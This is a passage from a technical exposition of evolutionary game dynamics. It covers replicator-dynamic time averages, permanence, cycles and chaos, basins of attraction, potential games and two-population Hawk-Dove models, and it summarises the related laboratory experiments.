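$$x_i(t) = \frac{x_i(0)\,\exp\big(t\,(A X(t))_i\big)}{\sum_k x_k(0)\,\exp\big(t\,(A X(t))_k\big)}.$$

Apart from the starting shares, this is a logit choice against the average state $X(t)$, with noise level $1/t$. As $t$ grows, the noise vanishes and $x(t)$ gets closer to a best reply to $X(t)$. If one strategy earns 0.1 more than another against the average state at $t = 100$, the ratio of its share to the other's has grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

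The average itself moves according to $\dot X = (x - X)/t$. If we measure time by $s = \log t$, this becomes

$$\frac{dX}{ds} = x - X,$$

which is approximately the best response dynamic. So the average of a population of imitators behaves, in the long run and on a logarithmic clock, like a population of optimisers. If the average converges, its limit must be a Nash equilibrium.

For $a < 0$, this argument leaves two possibilities, the centre and the Shapley triangle. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) give the direct calculation required for most paths in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) extends results on time averages to a wider class of learning rules, in which agents can respond to accumulated payoffs in ways other than the logit formula.

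Integrating growth rates also gives a bound on regret, the extra payoff a fixed strategy would have earned compared with the population. Over a period $T$, the regret for strategy $k$ is at most $\log(1/x_k(0))/T$ per unit of time. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal starting shares, this bound is about 0.011 after 100 units of time. Hofbauer and colleagues prove that the bound holds for any bounded stream of payoffs, whether or not the opponents follow the replicator dynamic.

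### Permanence

The time-average theorem requires that paths stay away from the boundary. The replicator dynamic is permanent in a game if there is a single $\delta > 0$ such that, from every interior starting state, every share eventually stays above $\delta$. The dynamic is not permanent in Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a = 0$. Each closed path keeps some distance from the boundary, but no $\delta$ works for all of them, and a series of small shocks could carry the population to the boundary.

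Permanence implies that the game has exactly one interior equilibrium and that the time averages of all interior paths converge to it. A game with no interior equilibrium cannot be permanent, because all its paths approach the boundary.

In 1987 W. Jansen gave a sufficient condition that needs only the rest points on the boundary. The dynamic is permanent if some interior state $p$ satisfies

$$p\cdot Ab > b\cdot Ab \quad\text{for every rest point } b \text{ on the boundary.}$$

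The difference between the two sides of the condition is the sum of the strategies' growth rates at $b$, weighted by $p_i$. Strategies in use at $b$ have zero growth rate there, so the condition requires the absent strategies to have a positive weighted average growth rate at every boundary rest point. Near $b$, the product $x_1^{p_1}\cdots x_n^{p_n}$ grows at approximately the rate given by the weighted sum. A path close to the boundary may not converge to a rest point, but its time averages there behave like boundary rest points, so the product still rises over long enough periods and the path moves away from the boundary.

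In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the boundary rest points are the corners. With $p$ at the centre, the left side exceeds the right by $a/3$ at each corner, so the dynamic is permanent when $a > 0$. With unequal wins and losses, a suitable $p$ exists exactly when the product of the wins exceeds the product of the losses. A game with a strict equilibrium is never permanent, because no absent strategy can invade at that equilibrium.

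### Closed paths and chaos

In the replicator dynamic with three strategies and linear payoffs, closed paths occur only in continuous families, as with $a = 0$. A population therefore can't settle into one particular cycle from a range of starting states.

The proof uses a translation into ecology. Josef Hofbauer showed that the ratios $y_i = x_i/x_n$ turn the replicator dynamic with $n$ strategies into the Lotka-Volterra equations for $n - 1$ interacting species, apart from a change of speed. With three strategies these are

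$$\dot y_1 = y_1(r_1 + c_{11}y_1 + c_{12}y_2), \qquad \dot y_2 = y_2(r_2 + c_{21}y_1 + c_{22}y_2).$$

Any closed path must surround an interior rest point, and we can assume that there is only one, since a line of rest points would cut through the path. Multiplying both velocities by $y_1^{p-1}y_2^{q-1}$ changes the speed along each path but not the path itself. The divergence of the rescaled flow, the rate at which it expands small areas, is this positive factor times an expression linear in $y_1$ and $y_2$, which suitable exponents $p$ and $q$ reduce to the constant $D = p\,r_1 + q\,r_2$. If $D \neq 0$, the rescaled flow expands areas everywhere or shrinks them everywhere, so there can be no closed path, because the flow would map the region inside it onto itself. If $D = 0$, the rescaled flow preserves areas and some function of the state stays constant along every path. Any closed path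 then has other closed paths next to it.

The restriction does not hold under other imitative dynamics. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win worth 2.1, under the concave copying rule discussed earlier, paths that start near the centre converge to it and paths that start near the boundary converge to the boundary, so some closed path must separate the two regions.

With four strategies, the replicator dynamic itself can have attracting cycles, and Hofbauer and Sigmund note that simulations also produce chaotic attractors. On such an attractor, paths never repeat, and populations that start almost identically soon end up in quite different states. One example comes from a three-species Lotka-Volterra model in which Alain Arneodo, Pierre Coullet and Charles Tresser found chaos in 1980. Translated back into a game, it reads:

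| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −12 | 0 | 22 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | −21 | −4 | 0 | 35 |
| 4 | 10 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Each row sums to 10, so the even split is an equilibrium. It is the only interior one, and its eigenvalues are about $-3.18$ and $0.34 \pm 1.98i$. Paths approach it quickly along one direction and spiral away slowly in the others. A path winds outwards, swings back towards the centre and winds outwards again, making an irregular number of turns each time. As long as the path stays away from the boundary, the time-average theorem still applies, and each strategy's long-run average share is one quarter, even though we can't forecast the population's state far ahead.

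### Losing every strategy used in equilibrium

Near the boundary, even this weak connection to equilibrium can fail. Viossat (2007), in *The replicator dynamics does not lead to correlated equilibria*, tests this connection using correlated equilibrium, a more permissive concept than Nash equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of strategies from a known joint distribution and privately recommends one to each player. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player gains by disobeying when the other obeys. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the draws are independent.

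Viossat adds a fourth strategy to an unstable Rock-Paper-Scissors game. With one choice of numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.02 |
| Paper | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.02 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Fourth | −0.147 | −0.147 | −0.147 | 0 |

The even mixture of the first three strategies earns $-0.167$ against each of them, and Fourth earns slightly more. The even mixture is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the only correlated equilibrium left is for everyone to play Fourth.

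Yet Fourth dies out from a large set of interior states. The other three strategies earn the same against Fourth, so their relative shares follow the same paths as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, but more slowly, and spiral towards the boundary loop. The average payoff on that loop is 0 at the corners and never falls below $-0.125$. Fourth earns $-0.147$ there, so its share shrinks everywhere near the loop. The population ends up cycling among the other three strategies, which have zero probability in every correlated equilibrium.

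The all-Fourth state is strict and therefore asymptotically stable, so populations that start close enough to it converge to it. Viossat's *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium* extends the example to an open set of games and to the best response, Brown-von Neumann-Nash and all suitably regular monotonic dynamics. The bound on regret still holds, and it guarantees that average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, where players only have to do as well as they would by committing to one strategy in advance.

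### Discrete time

When generations are separate, the replicator dynamic becomes the map from Dekel and Scotchmer's example, with $B$ background offspring per agent. Subtracting the old share $x_i$ from the new share $x_i'$ gives

$$x_i' - x_i = \frac{x_i\,[F_i(x) - \bar F(x)]}{B + \bar F(x)}.$$

Each generation therefore takes a straight step of size $h = 1/(B + \bar F)$ along the replicator velocity. Rest points do not change, but their stability can. If $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the differential equation at a rest point, the map multiplies the corresponding deviation by $1 + h\lambda$ each generation. The deviation shrinks only if $|1 + h\lambda| < 1$, which means

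$$h < \frac{-2\,\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda}{|\lambda|^2}.$$

Discrete steps are especially likely to destabilise a spiralling path, because a straight step along the tangent of a circle always ends outside it. The inward pull has to make up for this. At the centre of Rock-Paper-Scissors, the stability condition simplifies to $B > 1/a$. With $a = 1$ and $B = 1/2$, small deviations from the centre grow by about 2.5 per cent per generation, although the centre attracts every interior path in continuous time. With $a = 0$, the closed curves of continuous time become outward spirals for every $B$.

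A population of optimising agents can also cycle. In *Stability of Evolutionary Dynamics on Time Scales* (2012), a fraction $h$ of the population switches to the best reply in each period. If $h = 1$, everyone switches at once, and a Rock-Paper-Scissors population jumps from corner to corner of the simplex.

### Laboratory tests

Early experiments found little sign of cycles. *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009) matched subjects in random pairs to play Rock-Paper-Scissors games with a fourth strategy, and the data were noisy. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) let subjects move in nearly continuous time. Students in groups of eight saw a triangle on a screen, coloured to show what every possible mixture of strategies would currently earn, and clicked on the mixture they wanted. There were eleven sessions,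 each with 25 three-minute periods.

All the games had the same equilibrium, with shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 for Rock, Paper and Scissors and a payoff of 48. Relative to a draw, wins were larger than losses in the stable game and smaller in the unstable games. One unstable game reversed the direction of the cycle. In the "slow" condition, a mixture took ten seconds to move from one corner of the strategy simplex to another, while in the "instant" condition it changed immediately. In two discrete conditions, all players moved simultaneously every nine seconds.

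The researchers counted how often the population crossed a line from the equilibrium to the edge in each direction. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on “Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game”*, found two errors in the counting program. These are their corrected averages per period, where an index of 1 means that every crossing was counter-clockwise:

| Game | Condition | Counter-clockwise | Clockwise | Rotation index |
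| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | instant | 25.2 | 5.5 | 0.65 |
| Stable | slow | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Stable | discrete, mixtures allowed | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| Stable | discrete, pure only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Unstable | instant | 31.9 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Unstable | slow | 8.2 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Unstable | discrete, mixtures allowed | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Unstable | discrete, pure only | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
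| Unstable, reversed | slow | 0.3 | 8.5 | −0.93 |

Only the two discrete conditions of the stable game show no significant rotation. Wang, Zhu and Xu also find some rotation in these conditions when they count it around other points, but they chose those points after seeing the data.

Cycles were significantly larger in the unstable games, as the theory predicts. Average payoffs there were between 48.8 and 50.7, compared with 47.6 to 48.0 in the stable game, so cycling did raise payoffs. Average play also moved away from the Nash equilibrium toward the Shapley triangle's average, $(0.24, 0.31, 0.45)$. In the instant condition, average play was $(0.247, 0.318, 0.435)$.

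Under the replicator dynamic, cycles in the unstable games should have grown until they reached the boundary, but they stayed smaller than even the Shapley triangle. Cycles in the stable game should have died out, but the population remained about 0.1 away from equilibrium. Cason and colleagues think that noisy best responses describe the data better, and suggest that large steps kept the population from settling in the stable game. In their model, at one noise level, that game's equilibrium is stable only if the population moves less than 30 per cent of the way to its noisy best response in each period.

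Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, kept the ordinary discrete format and varied only the payoff for a win. In each of 30 sessions, 12 subjects played 100 rounds against everyone else in their group. A win paid 1.1, 2 or 4, corresponding to $a = -0.9$, 0 or 2. For each round they counted how many subjects would have had to switch to produce four users of each strategy. Under independent random play, this count should average 1.91, with 95 per cent of session averages between 1.70 and 2.11. Nine of the ten sessions with $a = -0.9$ were above this range. Of the other 20 sessions, 19 were inside it and one was below. The equilibrium is the same in all three games, so the difference must come from its stability. The experiment did not distinguish $a = 0$ from $a = 2$.

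Cycles do appear in discrete time when sessions are long enough. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 60 groups of six students play 300 rounds in random pairs, with wins paying between 1.1 and 100. The groups rotated in the predicted direction at every payoff level, completing a circuit every 32 to 56 rounds on average. The rotation didn't fade in the second half of the sessions, even in games where the equilibrium is strongly stable.

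None of this is good evidence that people imitate. Subjects could see from the coloured triangle what unused strategies would earn, which pure imitators never learn. In the paired experiment, subjects saw only their opponent's choice and their own payoff, so they could have copied whoever beat them. But when a win paid at least 2, losers most often switched to the strategy that would have beaten their opponent. For example, a Rock player who lost to Paper tended to move to Scissors. This is a best reply to the last round, and it produces cycles without any copying.

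## Basins of attraction and stable sets of states

A population at an asymptotically stable state returns to it after any small enough disturbance, but asymptotic stability doesn't determine how small the disturbance must be. The state's basin of attraction may cover half the simplex or only a small part of it.

The basin of attraction of a state is the set of starting states whose paths converge to it. For a closed set of states $A$, the basin is the set of starting states from which the path's distance to $A$ goes to zero.

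### Basins are open and invariant

If $A$ is asymptotically stable and the dynamic is Lipschitz continuous, the basin of $A$ is open. Asymptotic stability gives $A$ an open neighbourhood $Y$ from which every path converges to $A$. For any state $x$ in the basin, the path from $x$ is inside $Y$ at some time $T$. If the dynamic has Lipschitz constant $K$, two paths that start a distance $d$ apart are at most $e^{KT}d$ apart at time $T$, as Sandholm notes. So paths that start close enough to $x$ are also in $Y$ at time $T$ and converge to $A$.

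The basin is also invariant. All states on one path have the same long-run behavior, so the basin contains either the whole path or none of it.

The basin of attraction of an asymptotically stable state is open, so it doesn't contain the states on its border. A border state can't belong to the basin of another asymptotically stable state either, because that basin is also open and the two don't overlap. A path that starts on the border stays on it, so the border consists of whole paths. Panageas and Piliouras (2014) use this fact to calculate basin sizes in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*.

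### The border in a two-strategy game

If 1-2-3 coordination has only its first two strategies, which pay 1 and 2 for coordinating, the border between the basins is the mixed equilibrium, at a two-thirds share of strategy 1. With $x$ for that share, the replicator dynamic is

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(3x-2).$$

If 66 per cent of agents start with strategy 1, 1 per cent still use it after 7.9 units of time. If 67 per cent start with it, 99 per cent use it after 10.2 units.

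Any dynamic that always moves towards the strategy with the higher expected payoff has the same border, so the replicator and best response dynamics have identical basins in this game. The border moves if agents "imitate if better" after single matches. A user of strategy 2 then copies a user of strategy 1 with probability $x^2$, because the strategy 2 user must have failed to coordinate and the strategy 1 user must have succeeded. The opposite switch has probability $1-x$, because it happens whenever the strategy 2 user coordinates and earns 2, which is more than strategy 1 can earn. The two probabilities are equal at $x \approx 0.618$, so strategy 1 needs fewer initial users to take over.

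### Three basins in 1-2-3 coordination

In 1-2-3 coordination, strategies 1 and 2 earn the same on the line $x_1 = 2x_2$. Payoff monotonicity then gives them equal growth rates, so the ratio of their shares stays at 2 and the population stays on the line. The lines $x_1 = 3x_3$ and $2x_2 = 3x_3$ are invariant for the same reason. Castro (2016), in *Learning by replicator and best-response*, generalizes this for the replicator dynamic by proving that the set of states at which two strategies earn the same is invariant if it contains the corners of all the other strategies.

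No path can cross these lines, so the strategy that earns the most at the start always earns the most. Its share keeps rising relative to the others, and everyone ends up using it. Each pure state's basin is therefore exactly the set of states at which its strategy is the only best reply:

| Final state | Condition on the starting state | Part of the triangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all 1 | $x_1 > 2x_2$ and $x_1 > 3x_3$ | 12.9% |
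| all 2 | $2x_2 > x_1$ and $2x_2 > 3x_3$ | 33.9% |
| all 3 | $3x_3 > x_1$ and $3x_3 > 2x_2$ | 53.2% |

At $(0.3, 0.4, 0.3)$, strategy 2 has the most users and grows at first under the replicator dynamic, but strategy 3 earns the most and eventually takes over.

The borders are three straight segments from the interior equilibrium $(6/11, 3/11, 2/11)$ to the mixed equilibria on the edges. Each edge equilibrium is a saddle, which attracts paths along its segment and repels them along its edge. The interior equilibrium repels in every direction.

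All payoff monotonic dynamics have these basins. The best response dynamic has them too, because it moves straight towards the corner of the current best reply, which remains the best reply along the way. In the wider class of Zino and colleagues, the paths into the saddles still separate the basins, but these paths can bend. If users of strategy 3 copy strategy 1 more readily than strategy 2, strategy 1 gains on strategy 2 even on the line where the two earn the same, so the basin of strategy 1 extends past that line.

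### Supports limit basins

Under an imitative dynamic, a path can approach a state only if every strategy that the state uses is present from the start. With $n$ strategies, a state that uses $m$ of them can therefore attract paths from at most $2^{n-m}$ of the $2^n-1$ possible supports. For example, if a game has ten strategies and its equilibrium uses three, the equilibrium can attract paths from at most 128 of the 1,023 supports.

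This is why global stability, as defined earlier, concerns only starting states whose support includes the required strategies. For example, the even split in Hawk-Dove is globally stable, although its basin excludes both corners. The excluded states have zero volume in the simplex, but a population will start at one of them if its members know only some of the strategies.

### Potential games

In some games, a single function of the state shows which way the population moves. A potential game has a function $f$ whose gradient gives the payoffs, up to an amount that is the same for all strategies:

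$$F_i(x) - F_j(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

Every game with a symmetric payoff matrix is a potential game, with $f$ equal to half the average payoff. For 1-2-3 coordination this gives $f = \tfrac12(x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 + 3x_3^2)$. Every two-strategy game also has a potential. In the two-road game it is $f = -x_1 - \tfrac43x_1^3 - 2x_2$. Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a = 0$ has no potential, because a potential would have to rise all the way around a closed path.

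Along a path with velocity $V(x)$,

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \sum_i V_i(x)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = V(x)\cdot F(x),$$

since the entries of $V$ sum to zero and the common amount drops out. Under positive correlation, the potential therefore rises whenever the population moves. If a path kept returning close to a state that is not at rest, $f$ would rise by at least some fixed amount each time, which is impossible because $f$ is bounded. Sandholm concludes that in a potential game, every path of an imitative dynamic approaches the set of restricted equilibria.

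Zino and colleagues state a stronger result for their wider class, that every path approaches the set of Nash equilibria of the game restricted to the strategies present at the start. Interior paths start with every strategy present, so they approach the set of Nash equilibria of the full game.

Their proof relies on a lemma that is not true in general. According to the lemma, if a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, $f$ is higher at every nearby state where somebody uses the best absent strategy than at the rest point. For a counterexample, suppose everyone uses strategy 1 and earns 1, while strategy 2 would earn 2 and strategy 3 would earn 0. If a few agents switch to strategy 2 and many more switch to strategy 3, $f$ falls.

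The theorem still holds when the rest points are isolated, because the limit points of a path form a connected set and the path therefore converges to a single rest point. The limit of an interior path is a Nash equilibrium under every weakly payoff positive dynamic, including those in this class. For symmetric payoff matrices, Weibull cites a proof by Viktor Losert and Ethan Akin that every replicator path converges to a single rest point even when the rest points are not isolated.

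An isolated rest point where the potential $f$ has a strict local maximum is asymptotically stable, even if that maximum is not global. In the 1-2-3 coordination game, $f$ equals 1/2, 1 and 3/2 at the three corners, and each corner has its own basin of attraction.

Agents can become worse off while the potential rises. In the two-road game, the potential $f$ is highest at the even split, where the average travel time is 2. If almost all drivers start on the long road, the average falls from about 2 to 1.81 as the share of drivers on the short road grows to 29 per cent. It then rises back towards 2 as the split becomes even.

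### Same rest points, different basins

Two dynamics can agree on every rest point and on which ones are stable, yet lead to different outcomes from almost every starting state. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, show this with a family of games indexed by a number $N$. For $N = 5$ the payoffs are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
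| 1 | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −123 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pure states of strategies 1 and 2 are strict equilibria. The only other Nash equilibrium, $(1/6, 0, 5/6)$, is a saddle. If the three strategies start with equal shares, their payoffs are −1.4, −39.7 and 0, and the average payoff is −13.7.

Under the replicator dynamic, strategy 1 grows because it earns far more than the average, even though strategy 3 earns even more. Strategy 2 falls below 1 per cent of the population within 0.1 units of time. Without strategy 2, strategy 1 earns more than strategy 3 as long as more than one sixth of the agents use strategy 1. Strategy 1 takes over, and everyone ends up earning 1.

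Under the best response dynamic, agents switch to strategy 3, and the shares using strategies 1 and 2 shrink at the same rate. After about three units of time, so few agents use strategy 1 that strategy 2 becomes the best reply. Agents then switch to strategy 2, and everyone ends up using it and earning 2.

The entries $-5$, $-0.2$ and $-123$ are the $N = 5$ case of $-N$, $-1/N$ and $2-N^3$. As $N$ grows, the part of the triangle from which the two dynamics reach the same equilibrium shrinks to zero.

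Even two imitative dynamics can lead from the same initial state to different outcomes. From equal shares in the game with $N=5$, the imitative logit dynamic with $\eta = 0.1$ also leads to strategy 2. At first, almost all agents who reconsider copy users of strategy 3, so strategies 1 and 2 shrink together, much as they do under best responses. How strongly agents respond to payoff differences therefore affects the basins but not the rest points.

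Best responses don't always find the better equilibrium. Golman and Page's second example adds predators and victims to a stag hunt:

| | Safe | Cooperate | Predator | Victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate | 1 | N + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predator | 0 | 0 | 0 | N² |
| Victim | 0 | 0 | −N² | 0 |

With $N = 10$ and equal starting shares, best responders first become predators, then switch to the safe strategy, which has a payoff of 2, once victims are rare. Under the replicator dynamic, the predators' gains and the victims' losses cancel out in the average payoff, and the share of cooperators rises throughout. Everyone ends up cooperating and gets a payoff of 11.

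Golman and Page also prove a limit on such disagreements. If a pure state resists invasion within a neighbourhood that doesn't shrink as the payoffs change, the overlap between its basins under the two dynamics can vanish only if its strategy is a best reply at almost no starting states. This is because the states where a strategy is a best reply form a convex set, which here includes the pure state. If that set keeps some volume, so does the part of it near the pure state, where both dynamics lead to that state. The theorem originally covered all equilibria that stay strict in the limit, but their erratum (2009) restricted it to those whose neighbourhood does not shrink.

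Adding even a small amount of a second rule can also change which equilibrium a population reaches. According to *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, this happens in a specific class of coordination games when the two rules are the replicator rule and one that imitates the best. So even if two rules agree on local stability, adding a small amount of one may change the other's basins.

### Measuring basins

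Panageas and Piliouras weight each equilibrium by the size of its basin, which gives the average outcome over uniformly random starting states. In 1-2-3 coordination, the average payoff is 2.40, compared with 3 at the best equilibrium. They prove that in congestion games with linear costs and in networks of coordination games, unstable equilibria have no weight, because the replicator dynamic reaches them only from a set of starting states with zero volume.

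In one Stag Hunt, a stag hunter earns 5 with another stag hunter and 0 with a hare hunter, while a hare hunter earns 4 with a stag hunter and 2 with another hare hunter. Stag is the better choice only if the other player chooses it with probability above 2/3, so in a single population Hare's basin of attraction is two thirds of the line of population states.

Panageas and Piliouras let the two players adjust separately, choosing Stag with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The ratio of $p^2(1-p)$ to $q^2(1-q)$ then stays constant along every interior path. It equals 1 at the mixed equilibrium, and therefore also on the border between the basins, which is

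$$q = \tfrac12\Big(1 - p + \sqrt{1+2p-3p^2}\Big).$$

The area below this curve is $(9 + 2\sqrt3\,\pi)/27 \approx 0.736$. Hare's basin is therefore larger than in the single population, although the payoffs are the same.

These percentages depend on the assumption that all starting states are equally likely. If most agents already use an established convention and a better one has only just appeared, whether the better one spreads depends on whether its basin reaches the part of the simplex where it is rare, and the basin's size is a poor guide to that.

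### Two attractors in Zeeman's game

Under the replicator dynamic, Zeeman's game has two attractors, the centre and the pure state of strategy 1. A population starting at $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$ spirals into the centre, where everyone earns 2/3. A population starting at $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$ goes to the pure state, where everyone earns 0.

The border between the basins is a single path that leaves the corner of strategy 2 and ends at a saddle, $(4/5, 0, 1/5)$. Both basins therefore reach that corner, so when almost everyone uses strategy 2, the outcome depends on how the few remaining agents are divided between strategies 1 and 3.

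Under the best response dynamic, the centre is unstable. Strategy 1 is the best reply at some states arbitrarily close to it, and from those states the population goes straight to the corner of strategy 1. The dynamics here differ in local stability as well as in basins, which is possible because the centre is not an ESS.

### Stable sets

A population may converge to a set of states without converging to any single state in it. The definitions of stability carry over to a closed set $A$ if we replace neighbourhoods of a state with neighbourhoods of $A$ and measure convergence by the distance to $A$. These definitions do not restrict how the population moves within $A$. For example, the whole simplex is always asymptotically stable, so asymptotic stability is informative only for smaller sets.

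Evolutionary stability extends to sets as well. Following Bernhard Thomas, Weibull calls a non-empty closed set $X$ an evolutionarily stable set if each state $x$ in $X$ has a neighbourhood in which

$$x\cdot F(y) \ge y\cdot F(y) \quad\text{for every state } y,$$

with strict inequality whenever $y$ is outside $X$. A single state forms such a set exactly when it is an ESS. Weibull proves that every evolutionarily stable set is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic. The proof replaces the relative entropy of one target state with the smallest relative entropy over the targets in $X$.

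In Loginov's game, where the payoffs are $1 + x_3$, 1 and 0, every state without strategy 3 is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. Together these states form an evolutionarily stable set, because for any $x$ among them

$$(x-y)\cdot F(y) = y_3\,(1 + x_1 - y_1),$$

which is positive when $0 < y_3 < 1$ and zero when $y_3 = 0$.

Weibull also considers a weaker condition, which compares $x$ only with states outside the set and still guarantees asymptotic stability. In the coordination game with payoffs 1 and 2, the set of all states with $x_1 \ge 0.8$ meets this weaker condition. The set is asymptotically stable only because every path that starts just outside it moves into it. The original condition excludes the set because some of its states do worse than neighbouring states within it.

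### Faces closed under weakly better replies

Sometimes we want to know only which strategies will survive. Let $H$ be a set of pure strategies. Weibull calls $H$ closed under weakly better replies if, at every state that uses only strategies in $H$, each strategy outside $H$ earns strictly less than the average payoff. A set containing a single strategy is closed in this sense exactly when the state where everyone plays that strategy is a strict equilibrium.

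If $H$ is closed in this sense, the face in which only strategies from $H$ may be present is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic. To prove this, let $s$ be the combined share of all strategies outside $H$. Payoffs are continuous, and the face is closed and bounded. There are therefore positive numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ such that every outside strategy earns at least $\delta$ less than the average whenever $s \le \varepsilon$. In that region

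$$\dot s = \sum_{i \notin H} x_i\,[F_i(x) - \bar F(x)] \le -\delta s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s(t) \le s(0)\,e^{-\delta t}.$$

Paths that start near the face therefore stay near it and converge to it. The proof works for any dynamic under which the shares of strategies with below-average payoffs shrink, including payoff positive and convex monotonic dynamics. Under other payoff monotonic dynamics, the share of such a strategy may grow, so the proof does not cover them.

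Weibull illustrates the theorem by adding a fourth strategy to Rock-Paper-Scissors. With $a = -1/2$ and one choice of the other payoffs, the game is:

| | Rock | Scissors | Paper | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Paper | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When Fourth is absent, the average payoff lies between 5/6 and 1, while Fourth would earn 0.5. The set of the first three strategies is therefore closed under weakly better replies. If a share $s$ of the agents use Fourth, they each earn $0.5 + 0.5s$, and the other agents earn on average between $\tfrac56(1-s)$ and $1-s$. Fourth therefore dies out if its initial share is below 1/4 and takes over if its initial share is above 1/3. Between these two values, the outcome can depend on the mix of the other three strategies.

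The face without Fourth is asymptotically stable, although no individual state on it is, because populations on the face generally spiral out towards the boundary loop. If a population starts near this face, we can therefore predict which strategies will survive without predicting their shares.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose strategies 1 and 2 each earn 2 against themselves, 0 against each other and 1 against strategy 3, while strategy 3 earns 1 against either of them and 0 against itself. At $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ strategy 3 would earn exactly the average, so the set of strategies 1 and 2 is not closed. But at every state with $0 < x_3 < 1$, strategy 3 earns at least $x_3(1-x_3)$ less than the average, so it dies out and the edge $x_3 = 0$ is asymptotically stable.

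A simpler necessary condition is that, at the pure state of any strategy $j$ in $H$, no strategy $i$ outside $H$ earns more than $j$. If $i$ did earn more and a few users of $i$ joined a population of $j$-users, support invariance would keep the path on the edge between $i$ and $j$, and the share of $i$ would grow until the population left the neighbourhood of the face. This test can often rule out a face using only the payoff matrix.

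## Games between distinct populations

In many games the players have different roles, such as buyer and seller or owner and intruder. If each role has its own population, agents copy only others in the same role. Most earlier results still hold, but under the replicator dynamic no mixed equilibrium can be asymptotically stable.

### One equation for each population

Suppose row players come from one population and column players from another. Let $x_i$ be the share of row players who use strategy $i$, and $y_j$ the share of column players who use strategy $j$. When they meet, the row player earns $A_{ij}$ and the column player earns $B_{ij}$. The standard two-population replicator dynamic, which Peter Taylor proposed in 1979, is

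$$\dot x_i = x_i\,[(Ay)_i - x\cdot Ay], \qquad \dot y_j = y_j\,[(B^{T}x)_j - y\cdot B^{T}x],$$

where $B^T$ is $B$ with its rows and columns exchanged. A strategy's growth rate is still its payoff minus the average payoff in its own population. But the payoff now depends only on the other population, because agents never meet members of their own.

Because of the factors $x_i$ and $y_j$, a strategy that is absent from a population stays absent from it. A state is at rest when all strategies in use within the same population earn the same payoff, though one population may earn more than the other. Lyapunov stable states and limits of interior paths are still Nash equilibria, for the same reason as before. A strict equilibrium, in which each population's pure strategy is its only best reply, is still asymptotically stable. Weibull proves the last three results for all weakly payoff positive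 dynamics.

### Hawk-Dove with one population and with two

Let $x$ and $y$ now be the shares of Hawks in the two populations. With the payoffs used earlier,

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(1-2y), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(1-2x).$$

If the two shares start equal, they stay equal, and both follow the single-population equation to one half. Any difference between them grows. If $u$ and $v$ are small deviations of $x$ and $y$ from one half, then to first order $\dot u = -v/2$ and $\dot v = -u/2$, so the sum $u+v$ shrinks at rate 1/2 while the difference $u-v$ grows at rate 1/2. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle.

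In a single population, extra Hawks reduce Hawk's payoff advantage over Dove. With two populations, extra Hawks in the first reduce Hawk's advantage in the second. The second population then shifts towards Dove, which increases Hawk's advantage in the first.

The ratio of $x(1-x)$ to $y(1-y)$ stays constant along every interior path, so we can follow a path without solving the equations. Suppose 10 per cent of the first population and 11 per cent of the second start as Hawks. Both shares rise at first. When the second population's share reaches one half, the first's has reached only 36 per cent, and it declines from then on. The populations end at one of the two asymmetric equilibria that a single population without roles cannot play. The second population is all Hawk and earns 2, while the first is all Dove and earns 0. The average payoff over both populations is 1, compared with 1/2 at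 the mixed equilibrium.

### A laboratory test

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this difference with the same subjects and the same payoffs:

| | Hawk | Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Dove | 3 | 9 |

With one population, theory predicts the mixed equilibrium, in which two thirds of the players are Hawks and everyone earns 5. With two populations, it predicts an asymmetric equilibrium, in which half of the players are Hawks, all on the same side. The Hawks earn 15 and the other side earns 3, so half of the subjects have a strong reason to resist this equilibrium.

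There were eight sessions, seven with 12 subjects and one with 10. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes, in which subjects could switch strategy at any time and earned payoffs continuously. For ten of the periods, each subject played against everyone else. For the other ten, the group was split in half and each subject played only against the other half. Half of the sessions used these two arrangements in the reverse order. Subjects knew that both arrangements were possible but never learned which one was in use. The computer chose their initial strategies at random.

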